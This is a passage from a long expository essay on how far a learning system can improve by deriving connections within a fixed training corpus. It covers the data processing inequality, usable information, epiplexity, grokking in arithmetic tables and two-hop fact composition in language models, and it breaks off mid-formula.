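# How much more capable a system can become by connecting what a small, fixed body of data already contains

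## What is being asked, and what information theory settles

In machine learning, a program acquires its abilities from examples rather than from rules that programmers write. These examples are the program's corpus. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, the corpus is text. A corpus is fixed if nobody adds to it once training begins. How much more capable can a program become after that point just by working out how the things it has already learned relate to one another?

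Mathematics gives some reason to expect large gains in capability, since mathematicians can work for decades from a page of axioms and prove new theorems. The question also matters in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that high-quality internet text is running out, and that standard theory appears to give no value to new training text that a machine makes from the old.

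A corpus can be small in length or in the range of ideas it covers. A million pages of sums, for example, would be long but cover very few ideas.

### How training works

A language model reads text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error that is often expressed in bits. If the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is one bit, and if it gave that token a probability of 1 in 1,024, the loss is ten bits.

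An epoch is one full pass through the corpus. Over many epochs, the loss on the corpus can fall very low simply because the network has memorised the text. Researchers therefore test the network on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. They also use regularisation, which is any technique that discourages memorising. The most common is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

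This procedure doesn't directly reward a conclusion that the corpus never states, though it can do so indirectly. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which the text names the criminal near the end of a murder mystery, and a model that predicts the name must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist, who may have picked the murderer first, never had to do this. But training rewards the model for working it out only because the name appears in the text.

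### Three kinds of growth

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The morning ferry reaches the island at 10.40" and, many pages away, "The island's only bus leaves at 10.30." A learner can improve by absorbing these sentences better, so that it recalls the times reliably however the question is worded. It can also derive that passengers on the morning ferry miss the bus. This is a connection, meaning a statement that follows from, or is suggested by, two or more items in the corpus but is written in none of them. If the corpus holds no trace of last Tuesday, the learner needs outside evidence to determine whether the ferry ran late that day.

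A system can therefore gain by absorbing the text, by deriving what follows from it, and by settling questions about the world that the text leaves open. These kinds of gain are harder to separate than they look in the example. From the two timetables, a learner might suspect that people in the north of the island seldom take the morning ferry. It can form this suspicion by thought alone, but it can't find out that way whether the suspicion is true, because the corpus doesn't entail it. Conversely, a corpus can contain enough scattered evidence to settle a question that all its writers believed to be open. A learner that assembles the evidence has derived the answer, even if the answer is new to everyone else.

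Any of these gains can raise a test score, and the score alone is not enough to identify which one did. Identifying it also requires knowing what was in the corpus, what the learner did with it, what else the learner received, and what a fair baseline scored.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, contains a theorem that looks like a flat negative answer. Let W be whatever feature of the world is in question, X the corpus and M the trained model. The world shapes the corpus, the corpus shapes the model, and W has no other route to M. Mathematicians write this chain as W → X → M. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which knowledge of X reduces uncertainty about W, on average, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. The data processing inequality is then

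I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X).

The model cannot carry more information about the world than the corpus does. The proof takes a few lines. Count the information that X and M jointly carry about W, first taking X and then adding M, and after that in the other order:

I(W; X, M) = I(W; X) + I(W; M | X)

I(W; X, M) = I(W; M) + I(W; X | M)

The bar means "given". Once X is known, M adds nothing about W, because everything in M that depends on W came through X. So I(W; M | X) is zero, and the two lines together give I(W; X) = I(W; M) + I(W; X | M). Since I(W; X | M) is never negative, I(W; M) is at most I(W; X). Random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters, don't change this result as long as they are independent of W.

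This settles the late ferry example. If the corpus contains no information about last Tuesday, a model derived only from that corpus has none either, no matter how large it is or how long it is trained.

The condition about routes carries a lot of weight, and in real experiments it often fails. Call everything that reaches the learner by a route other than the corpus outside information, and write A for it. The same proof, with the pair (X, A) in the place of X, gives

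I(W; M) ≤ I(W; X) + I(W; A | X),

so the last term is the most that outside information can contribute. Several things belong in A. Training text that another model has written, usually a stronger "teacher", brings with it some of what the teacher learned from its own, larger corpus. Parameters left over from earlier training do the same. If a person picks out the examples worth studying, that choice reflects what the person knows. So does a decision to stop training when the score on some test is highest.

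A checker, a procedure that determines whether an answer is right without being given the answer, is a borderline case. If the corpus already states the rules of chess, a program that applies them adds no bits in Shannon's sense, because its verdicts follow from the corpus. But the program saves the learner the work of applying the rules, and its verdicts still come from outside, so they belong on the list.

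Assumptions built into the learner are the hardest item to see. Infinitely many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, so a learner that answers 10 is relying on a preference for simple rules that the four numbers do not supply. Weight decay and the network's architecture are preferences of this sort. Shannon's measure assigns no bits to a fixed design, because something that cannot vary resolves no uncertainty. But designers chose the architecture from many alternatives, knowing what sort of world the learner would face.

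### A number and its factors

The inequality leaves the main question unanswered because it measures what a corpus determines, not how much work it takes to derive it. For example, 8051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97. Given 8051, no uncertainty about its factors remains, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has the number also has the factors. But someone who has found the factors can do things that others can't, such as reducing 83/8051 to 1/97 at sight.

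The factors of 8051 are easy to find. A person who tries the primes in order finds one at the twenty-third, and one who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² gets (90 − 7)(90 + 7) immediately. For suitably chosen numbers of several hundred digits, the factors are just as fully determined, but no publicly known method finds them in any reasonable time on existing computers. Much of modern encryption depends on this difficulty.

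A gain in derivation is of this kind. It makes available something the corpus already determined, without changing I(W; X). A model may also be far below the bound set by the inequality, having extracted only a small part of what its corpus carries about W. The inequality does not determine how much room for growth remains.

### Usable information

To measure such gains one needs an account of information in which the learner's limits appear. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one. Choose a set V of prediction rules that the learner is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any rule in V achieves in predicting Y with no evidence, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest it achieves with X to go on. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

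I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The definition requires that the learner always be free to ignore X, which keeps the quantity from going negative. If V contains every possible rule, the quantity equals Shannon's mutual information.

When V is smaller, the usable information can be less than the Shannon information. Suppose two coins are tossed, and Y is whether they match. If the learner's rules can only give each coin a weight and add the weights up, no choice of weights predicts Y better than even odds, so the usable information is zero. Yet the two coins together determine Y, and the Shannon information is one bit. If an earlier step compares the coins and the learner receives the result, the usable information becomes one bit, even though the comparison adds no new information about the coins. The comparison is a simple example of a connection, since neither coin contains it.

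Xu and colleagues use encryption as an example. Given unlimited computation, a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key system, carries the same Shannon information about its subject as the plain message. But a human reader or an ordinary language program gets almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase Shannon information.

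This is a real clarification, but the example leaves out what decryption requires. In practice the person who decrypts holds the private key, which for the learner is outside information. The cipher is secure because a learner without the key would need too much computation to break it. The definition counts neither the key nor the computation. Finzi and colleagues similarly object that V limits the time a learner spends using a prediction rule but not the time it takes to find one. The choice of V also matters a good deal. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that the amount of usable information depends as much on the assumptions built into the predictor as on the data. For a fixed corpus, then, usable information can show that a connection has become available to a particular learner, but not whether that learner could have found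 it unaided.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues charge the learner for both finding and using a model, and they also separate two things that usable information leaves together, the pattern in the data and the noise. They start from an old principle, that the best explanation of some data is the one that makes the total description shortest, counting both the explanation and whatever it fails to predict. Their addition is a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within T and assign probabilities to the data X, take the one that minimises

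|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss on the data. For this best program, |P| is the epiplexity S_T(X), short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X). Epiplexity is thus the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time would find it worthwhile to store. The rest looks like chance to that learner, whether or not it is.

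Both quantities can grow by computation alone. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a seed of k random bits into n bits that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of its output is at most k. Assuming such generators exist, as cryptographers do, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy, which measures how random it appears, is close to n, while its epiplexity, which measures how much there is to learn from it, stays near a constant.

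Their experiment on cellular automata shows when computation does better. The automaton is a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models on 100 million tokens of these pairs to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly and had little structure to store. Under rule 30, the loss never fell and the measured epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept declining slowly throughout training, and the models accumulated a large amount of structure. The three programs were practically the same size and ran for the same number of steps, but only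 rule 54 gave the models much structure to learn.

A simulator, not the models themselves, worked out the consequences of the eight bits and supplied 100 million tokens of the results. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to market simulations, adds that the epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

Finzi and colleagues found something close to this collapse in a further test with rule 54. One model had to predict the final row directly, while another could write out the intermediate rows. The direct model did better with little computation, and it stored more structure as its compute budget rose, probably a catalogue of recurring patterns and the results of their collisions. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it with a much shorter description, most likely because it had learned the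 rule itself and was running it. Epiplexity can therefore drop just as ability jumps, so it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of capability.

Their chess experiment is closer to the case of a fixed corpus. They wrote out a collection of recorded games in two orders, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Both versions contain the same games and the same Shannon information. Working out the final position from the moves is routine, but working backwards requires reconstructing what must have happened. Models trained with the position first ended with a higher loss and also a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other models at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side had the better position. Changing only the order had let models learn more from the same games. However, the researchers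 chose that order, and the new tasks required examples beyond the original games.

A fixed corpus also limits how much structure a learner can extract. Using published formulas for how loss falls with model size and data, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the structure extracted from D tokens levels off as computation increases, at a value proportional to D^(1−β), where β is a constant of the data set. If β were 0.3, ten times the text would raise this limit about fivefold. The calculation covers models that learn by predicting the data, but not systems that write down what follows from their corpus and then train on the result.

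The measure has other weaknesses. No one can search through all programs, so the estimates come from neural networks. The faster method takes the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss, and its inventors concede that it is not rigorous. The more careful method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives figures several times smaller, though the two tend to rank data sets alike. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) objects that neither method yields a signal that can be computed quickly enough to steer training batch by batch. According to *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026), epiplexity is a static measure of the structure available in principle and leaves out what it takes to acquire that structure in an actual training run. Finzi and colleagues themselves warn that a model can store much structure that is useless for the task at hand.

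### What a finite set of axioms can prove

Mathematics is the purest example of deriving results from a small, fixed body of data, and it has its own theorem limiting what can be derived. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while most strings of a million random digits can't be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

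In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that for any sound system of axioms there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though the statement is true of nearly all long strings. If the system could prove it, we could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes K(x) > L for some x, and prints that x. The program contains the axioms, some fixed machinery and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write down. If the axioms and machinery take 3,000 bits, the program is shorter than L once L exceeds about 3,012. It would then print a string that the system had proved no program that short could print, so the system would have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do.

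Finzi and colleagues note that L is no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, while the largest AI models have encoded terabytes. So a learner may keep finding shorter and better explanations of its corpus, but if the best one it has found is longer than a few thousand bits, it can never prove that no shorter one exists.

Chaitin (1982), in *Godel's Theorem and Information*, suggested more broadly that a theorem containing more information than the axioms cannot follow from them. Taken literally, and with K as the measure, this is false. The ordinary axioms of arithmetic prove n = n for every whole number n. When n has a million random digits, this theorem is far more complex than the axioms. Conversely, Raatikainen, in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, observes that many simple theorems are provable only from axioms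 more complex than they are. In a longer paper, *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen also rejects the standard view that the complexity of a theory determines its constant L. The proof above gives only an upper bound on L, which does not by itself measure the theory's strength. The dispute has not ended, and Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, sets out a new strategy for vindicating Chaitin's claims.

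None of this limits how many theorems a small set of axioms yields, or how useful they are. A short program that runs forever can list every theorem of arithmetic. But the list is of little use, because the valuable theorems are scattered among endless trivial ones like n = n.

### The number of possible connections

The same difficulty arises with ordinary facts. A tiny corpus of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs that might be related, and about 166 million triples.

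| Facts taken together | Groups among 1,000 facts | Time at one group per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | about 6 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 5 years |
| 4 | about 41 billion | about 1,300 years |

A faster machine that processed a million groups per second would finish the groups of four in half a day, but it would take more than forty years to finish the groups of six. There are also more connections than groups, because one pair of facts can suggest several.

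Nearly all of these groups are worthless. The melting point of copper and the name of the river through Paris, for example, imply nothing together beyond the two facts themselves. A learner therefore needs a way to find promising groups without checking them all, and it needs to judge very accurately the ones it finds. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 is worth having, about 50 in all, and that a judge accepts all of these but also wrongly accepts one per cent of the rest. It will accept about 5,000 worthless pairs along with the 50, so about 99 per cent of the accepted pairs will be bad. If the learner then trains on everything it accepted, it will train mostly on worthless connections, and repeatedly training models on unchecked output from earlier models is known to lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety.

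How hard it is to judge a proposed answer depends on the subject. One multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051. The rules of a game such as chess determine who has won, which is why a program can learn the game by playing against itself. But when two facts about a disease seem to point to a treatment, the corpus contains no comparable test. Further reading may make the idea more or less plausible, but eventually somebody must try the treatment on patients, and the result of that trial is information from outside the corpus.

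## Arithmetic tables: finding the rule long after memorising the examples

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described a small neural network that memorised half of an arithmetic table almost at once, failed on the other half for a very long time, and then learned to fill it in nearly perfectly. They named this late improvement grokking. The training data never changed, so the new ability came from further training on examples the network had already memorised.

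### The experiment

Modular arithmetic works like a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 uses a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Division reverses multiplication. Modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tables of this kind. It had about 400,000 parameters. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. That table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, since division by zero is impossible, and they trained the network on a random half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol with no digits, so the symbols did not show that 12 comes after 11. The network could learn about a number only from the entries containing it.

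Within 1,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once, the network answered nearly all the training examples correctly. On the held-out half, it did about as well as random guessing, which is right once in 97 tries. It improved very little there until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step one million. Most practitioners would have stopped much earlier, because the loss on the held-out entries rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, which is the usual sign that a network is merely memorising.

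This thousandfold delay is an extreme case. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to emphasise how late the change can come. They found that long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest size from which the network could learn to fill in the held-out entries. When the network trained on more of the table, it improved on the training and held-out entries at closer to the same time.

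The network never received any held-out entries, but it did receive some outside information through its training settings. The researchers tuned these settings on two of the tables, and the network generalised only if its step size was within a fairly narrow range.

### What the network computes

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a similar network adds modulo 113. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939.

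As with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the examples determine the missing entries only for a learner that prefers simple rules. Here that preference leaves little doubt about the entries, because listing the 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, while a very short program can produce the whole table.

The network's method is to place the numbers around a circle. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as the count does at 113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

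cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

From these it scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is the correct sum and lower otherwise.

A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. At k = 14, the correct answer gets a score of 1 and an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4.

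Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The details depend on the network's design. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a simpler type of one-layer network uses about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here.

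Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could also track its growth during training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies and checked how much worse the network did on its training examples. The more its performance dropped, the more it was relying on the rule rather than on memory.

| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on held-out entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | High |
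| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule gradually takes over from memory | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers | Falls suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of the middle stage, the loss stayed flat on both the training examples and the held-out entries, even though the network was steadily building the rule. Presumably the memorised answers were still interfering with the correct ones. A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a learner has learned all it can from its corpus.

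### Why the rule replaces the list

A network that already answers every training example correctly might seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay supplies one. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the decay. The network can always reduce the first term by giving its correct answers a higher probability, but this generally takes larger parameters, which increase the second term. Training therefore favours whichever method achieves high probabilities with small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a method efficient.

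Memorising becomes less efficient with every example added, while the rule is as efficient for 10,000 examples as for 1,000. Given enough examples, the rule is more efficient, but it also takes longer to form, so the network memorises first and switches later. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues found that the rule never took over if it was the less efficient method, and that there was no delay if both methods developed at the same speed.

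In tests of the theory on real networks, those trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because the million-step run of 2022 had no weight decay. They suspect that the training procedure itself also favours efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does. The evidence for this is mixed, since the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained never grokked without some form of regularisation.

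### The minimum amount of data

If memorising a list requires larger weights with each added example, then for a short enough list it must require smaller weights than the rule does. Below that critical size, further training should not help. Varma and colleagues tested this by continuing to train networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from the full table, now using only a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the other entries fell from perfect to nearly zero. The networks had lost the rule, even though every remaining example obeyed it. As the theory predicts, accuracy collapsed at the same training set size however strong the weight decay was.

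To see what happens near the critical size, Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 entries each. At least six ended up with partial accuracy, in one case 83 per cent. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they learned the whole table. The researchers put the critical size somewhat below this range, so it is probably less than 12 per cent of the table.

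In practice, time runs out before the data reach this limit. One table Power and colleagues used lists the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of this table, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. Nobody has fully explained why the increase is so steep. Weight decay helped here too, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most other settings.

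### What makes the tables a favourable case

These tables suit a learner unusually well because one short rule covers every entry, there are no errors or exceptions, and the examples are a random sample of the whole table. Given a modest preference for simplicity, the examples determine every missing entry.

Even so, a rule that looks short to a mathematician may be hard for a network to find. Power and colleagues tried x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the network did not generalise within 100,000 training steps, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table. Yet it learned a rule that seems clumsier, which divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. Addition may be easy partly because it corresponds closely to turning around a circle, which the network can represent with a few sines and cosines.

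Designers can also build some of the rule into the network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes architectures that restrict the network's internal geometry or make it ignore the order of the two numbers, so that it can skip the memorising stage. That may save a lot of training, but the designers are then supplying part of what the network would otherwise have had to learn from the corpus.

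### Is grokking different from ordinary learning?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking is largely a curiosity of small artificial data sets. It becomes less pronounced as the data grow, and attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. *Omnigrok* (2022) did report it for images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the set-up slightly unusual. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers produce grokking in such data by starting the network with parameters much larger than usual. They add that grokking looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, which can jump while the loss changes less strikingly.

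Later experiments support the view that the delay is not essential. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of a division table. They also measured how long each size took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. Small networks found the rule faster than they could memorise, so they generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to store all the examples. The delay appeared in larger networks, which memorised faster.

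The delay began near the size at which the two times were equal. Song and Ye then used their measurements to predict that for tables modulo a prime above about 168, no network size would show a delay consistently. They tested the primes 197 and 199, and no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

Grokking doesn't seem to lead to a better rule, either. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two tasks and compared those that grokked with those that improved steadily. Both kinds learned the same features. Some of the steadily trained networks could be compressed to a twenty-fifth of their original size, five times the compression possible with the grokked networks.

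The efficiency explanation has a rival, which *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes as the prominent view. In this account, a network hardly changes its internal features at first and starts to learn useful ones only later. The paper presents a training method, GrokAlign, that shortened the delay more than two earlier methods did. If the delay can be shortened or avoided, the main lesson for a fixed corpus is that a network can find the rule at all. Training for much longer matters only when the network memorises faster than it generalises and has enough data to learn the rule eventually.

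### Grokking in language models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents very long training as a possible way for language models to keep improving when new text runs out. It is harder to tell whether anything like grokking happens in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, because the model usually goes through the text about once and there is no single table with missing entries to test.

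In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training text exceeded this capacity, the models memorised less of the detail and relied more on general patterns. They also call this shift grokking, but it comes from adding data, whereas the arithmetic networks changed with more training on the same data.

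At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 2022 network could have stored about 1.4 million bits. The answers in its training set came to about 31,000 bits, so lack of space can't explain the arithmetic result.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a delay between memorising and generalising in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten copies saved at regular intervals during pretraining. In each of four areas (mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge), they measured the loss on 10,000 training passages and the score on 10,000 test questions. Before testing, they briefly trained each copy to follow instructions. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low.

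The researchers did not find a single late jump across the whole model. They then sorted the passages by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them consistently, and matched groups of passages with groups of questions on similar subjects. In the matched mathematics groups they plotted, the test score rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

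OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialised parts. After memorisation, the routes that different passages took became more alike, and this similarity closely tracked test scores in all four areas.

I would not put much weight on the jumps, because the sorting partly creates them. When questions are grouped by when the model starts to answer them correctly, each group's accuracy must rise at that point.

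The correlations with routing are also based on at most ten copies, and almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with a rising score. Li and colleagues accept that a low loss on text the model has not yet reached comes from combining things it learned earlier, and so is not memorising in the usual sense.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that the extra training before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains, and that the study has no held-out set to compare with the training passages.

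Muckatira and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to the original design. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They then divided the pairs by whether the crucial phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text.

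Six of the benchmark's 67 sets of sentence pairs met the study's conditions, which included a requirement that the models learn the point of grammar neither too early nor too late to measure. In five of the six, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the unfamiliar phrases 100 to 900 steps after reaching it on the familiar ones. Random divisions of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag.

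The lag is real, but memorising may not be its cause. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and random divisions do not control for that. The models had also seen the grammar of the unfamiliar phrases in other training sentences, so only the exact wording was new. Most importantly, these models and OLMoE were still training on new text when the later ability appeared, and that text may have produced it, whereas the arithmetic networks had only their original examples. Small transformers trained on a fixed set of artificial facts are more comparable to the arithmetic networks, and Li and colleagues cite work in which such transformers began to combine the facts only long after memorising them.

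## Facts learned separately: does a model join them?

The arithmetic networks could fill in a table because one short rule covers every entry. Most knowledge follows no such rule. For example, a person's birthplace can't be worked out from their name, so a model has to store such facts one at a time and retrieve two before it can connect them.

Suppose one document in a corpus says that Russ is married to Hay, another says that Hay was born in the city of Showing, and no document mentions Russ and Showing together. The corpus still determines the answer to the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" This is a two-hop question, meaning that answering it requires joining two separately stated facts.

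A language model can answer "Showing" at once, or it can first write out that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. Writing out the steps makes the task much easier. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is part of the text it reads, and it only has to recall where Hay was born. To answer at once, the network has to find Hay and then Hay's birthplace while computing a single token.

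In ordinary training, a model cannot write out steps before it predicts the next token, so any connections that training alone builds must work without written steps.

### Reversed facts and scattered evidence

A model can have trouble recalling even a single fact in the reverse of the direction in which it learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small set of texts. Given the film, the models could not name the director.

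Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. They scored the correct name against three wrong ones, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model was almost never right, because it scored names that had followed a description during training higher, and the correct name never had.

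Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that models could make an inference that looks much harder. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between various well-known cities and a city labelled only by a code. No training example identified the coded city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any steps. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

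The difference probably comes from what training rewards. If the model links the code to Paris, it predicts every distance better, so all the examples push its parameters the same way. But a model can predict Barrington's film from her name without being able to predict her name from the film, and learning the reverse would not improve its predictions on any training example. The Paris result also relied on outside information, since the model had learned where the cities are in earlier training.

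Reversing a fact is still hard, but less so when the fact belongs to a larger body of related facts. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone on a richer data set did somewhat better than chance on reversed statements. They suggest that the other facts may help. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may not be able to reverse this directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can use that to associate eagles with birds.

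### Two facts in separate documents

The question about Russ comes from an experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024). The researchers invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one spouse in each, then fine-tuned four models on these facts in many different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so the models saw many examples of joining the two facts. The researchers then asked the models the two-hop question about the other 243 couples.

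All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, could recall the separate facts and answered well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, it was about the same for the correct cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions.

However, when the two facts about a couple were in the same training document, Llama 3 (an open model with 8 billion parameters) could answer some of the questions directly. It could also answer some without fine-tuning if the prompt contained the facts, even when they were mixed with facts about ten other couples. But when facts about ten other couples came between the marriage and the birthplace in a training document, accuracy fell back to chance, although the loss remained better than chance.

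Balesni and colleagues point out that people tend to put facts in the same document when they already see them as related. A model that can join facts only when they appear together would mostly reproduce connections somebody had already made, so it would be of little use for finding new ones.

But their last experiment shows that models can sometimes join facts that nobody has put together. They taught Llama 3 facts about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages, and relied on its earlier training for facts about the real things. For example, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language is Scala, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language. The model answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly at once. It could answer only about 65 per cent of the separate questions about real things such as Scala, so it joined the facts in perhaps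 a third of the cases where it had both. The people were fictional, so it cannot have memorised the answers. No one has yet explained why one invented fact and one real fact should be easier to join than two invented ones.

### Where the second lookup goes wrong

A transformer processes each token in one pass through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Earlier research suggests that a network stores each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers.

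This suggests that the problem is the order of the layers. If the network stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies Hay only after the computation has passed layer 10, and it can't go back. Writing "Hay" solves the problem because the computation for the next token starts again at the first layer.

Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it was not true of their models. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so the models should have scored around 50 per cent, but they scored at chance level. The researchers also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into layers above them, but the model still failed. They suspect that the network represents Hay in a form that is suitable for printing the name but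 may not be suitable for looking up a fact about Hay.

### Long training on joined facts

Much longer training can overcome part of the problem. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 random basic facts, 20 for each of 2,000 artificial entities. The transformers also trained on joined facts, such as "Barack's wife is born in 1964", derived from 95 per cent of the basic facts. The remaining 5 per cent appeared in training only on their own.

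In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 joined facts for each basic fact in the larger group. The network had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had never got more than 9.2 per cent of the held-out joined facts right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed improvement is grokking, as seen with the arithmetic tables. But when the network had to join basic facts that it had seen only on their own, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

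The ratio of joined to basic facts determines how soon the improvement comes. Call the number of basic facts N and the ratio φ. A network that memorises everything has to store

N + φN = (1 + φ)N

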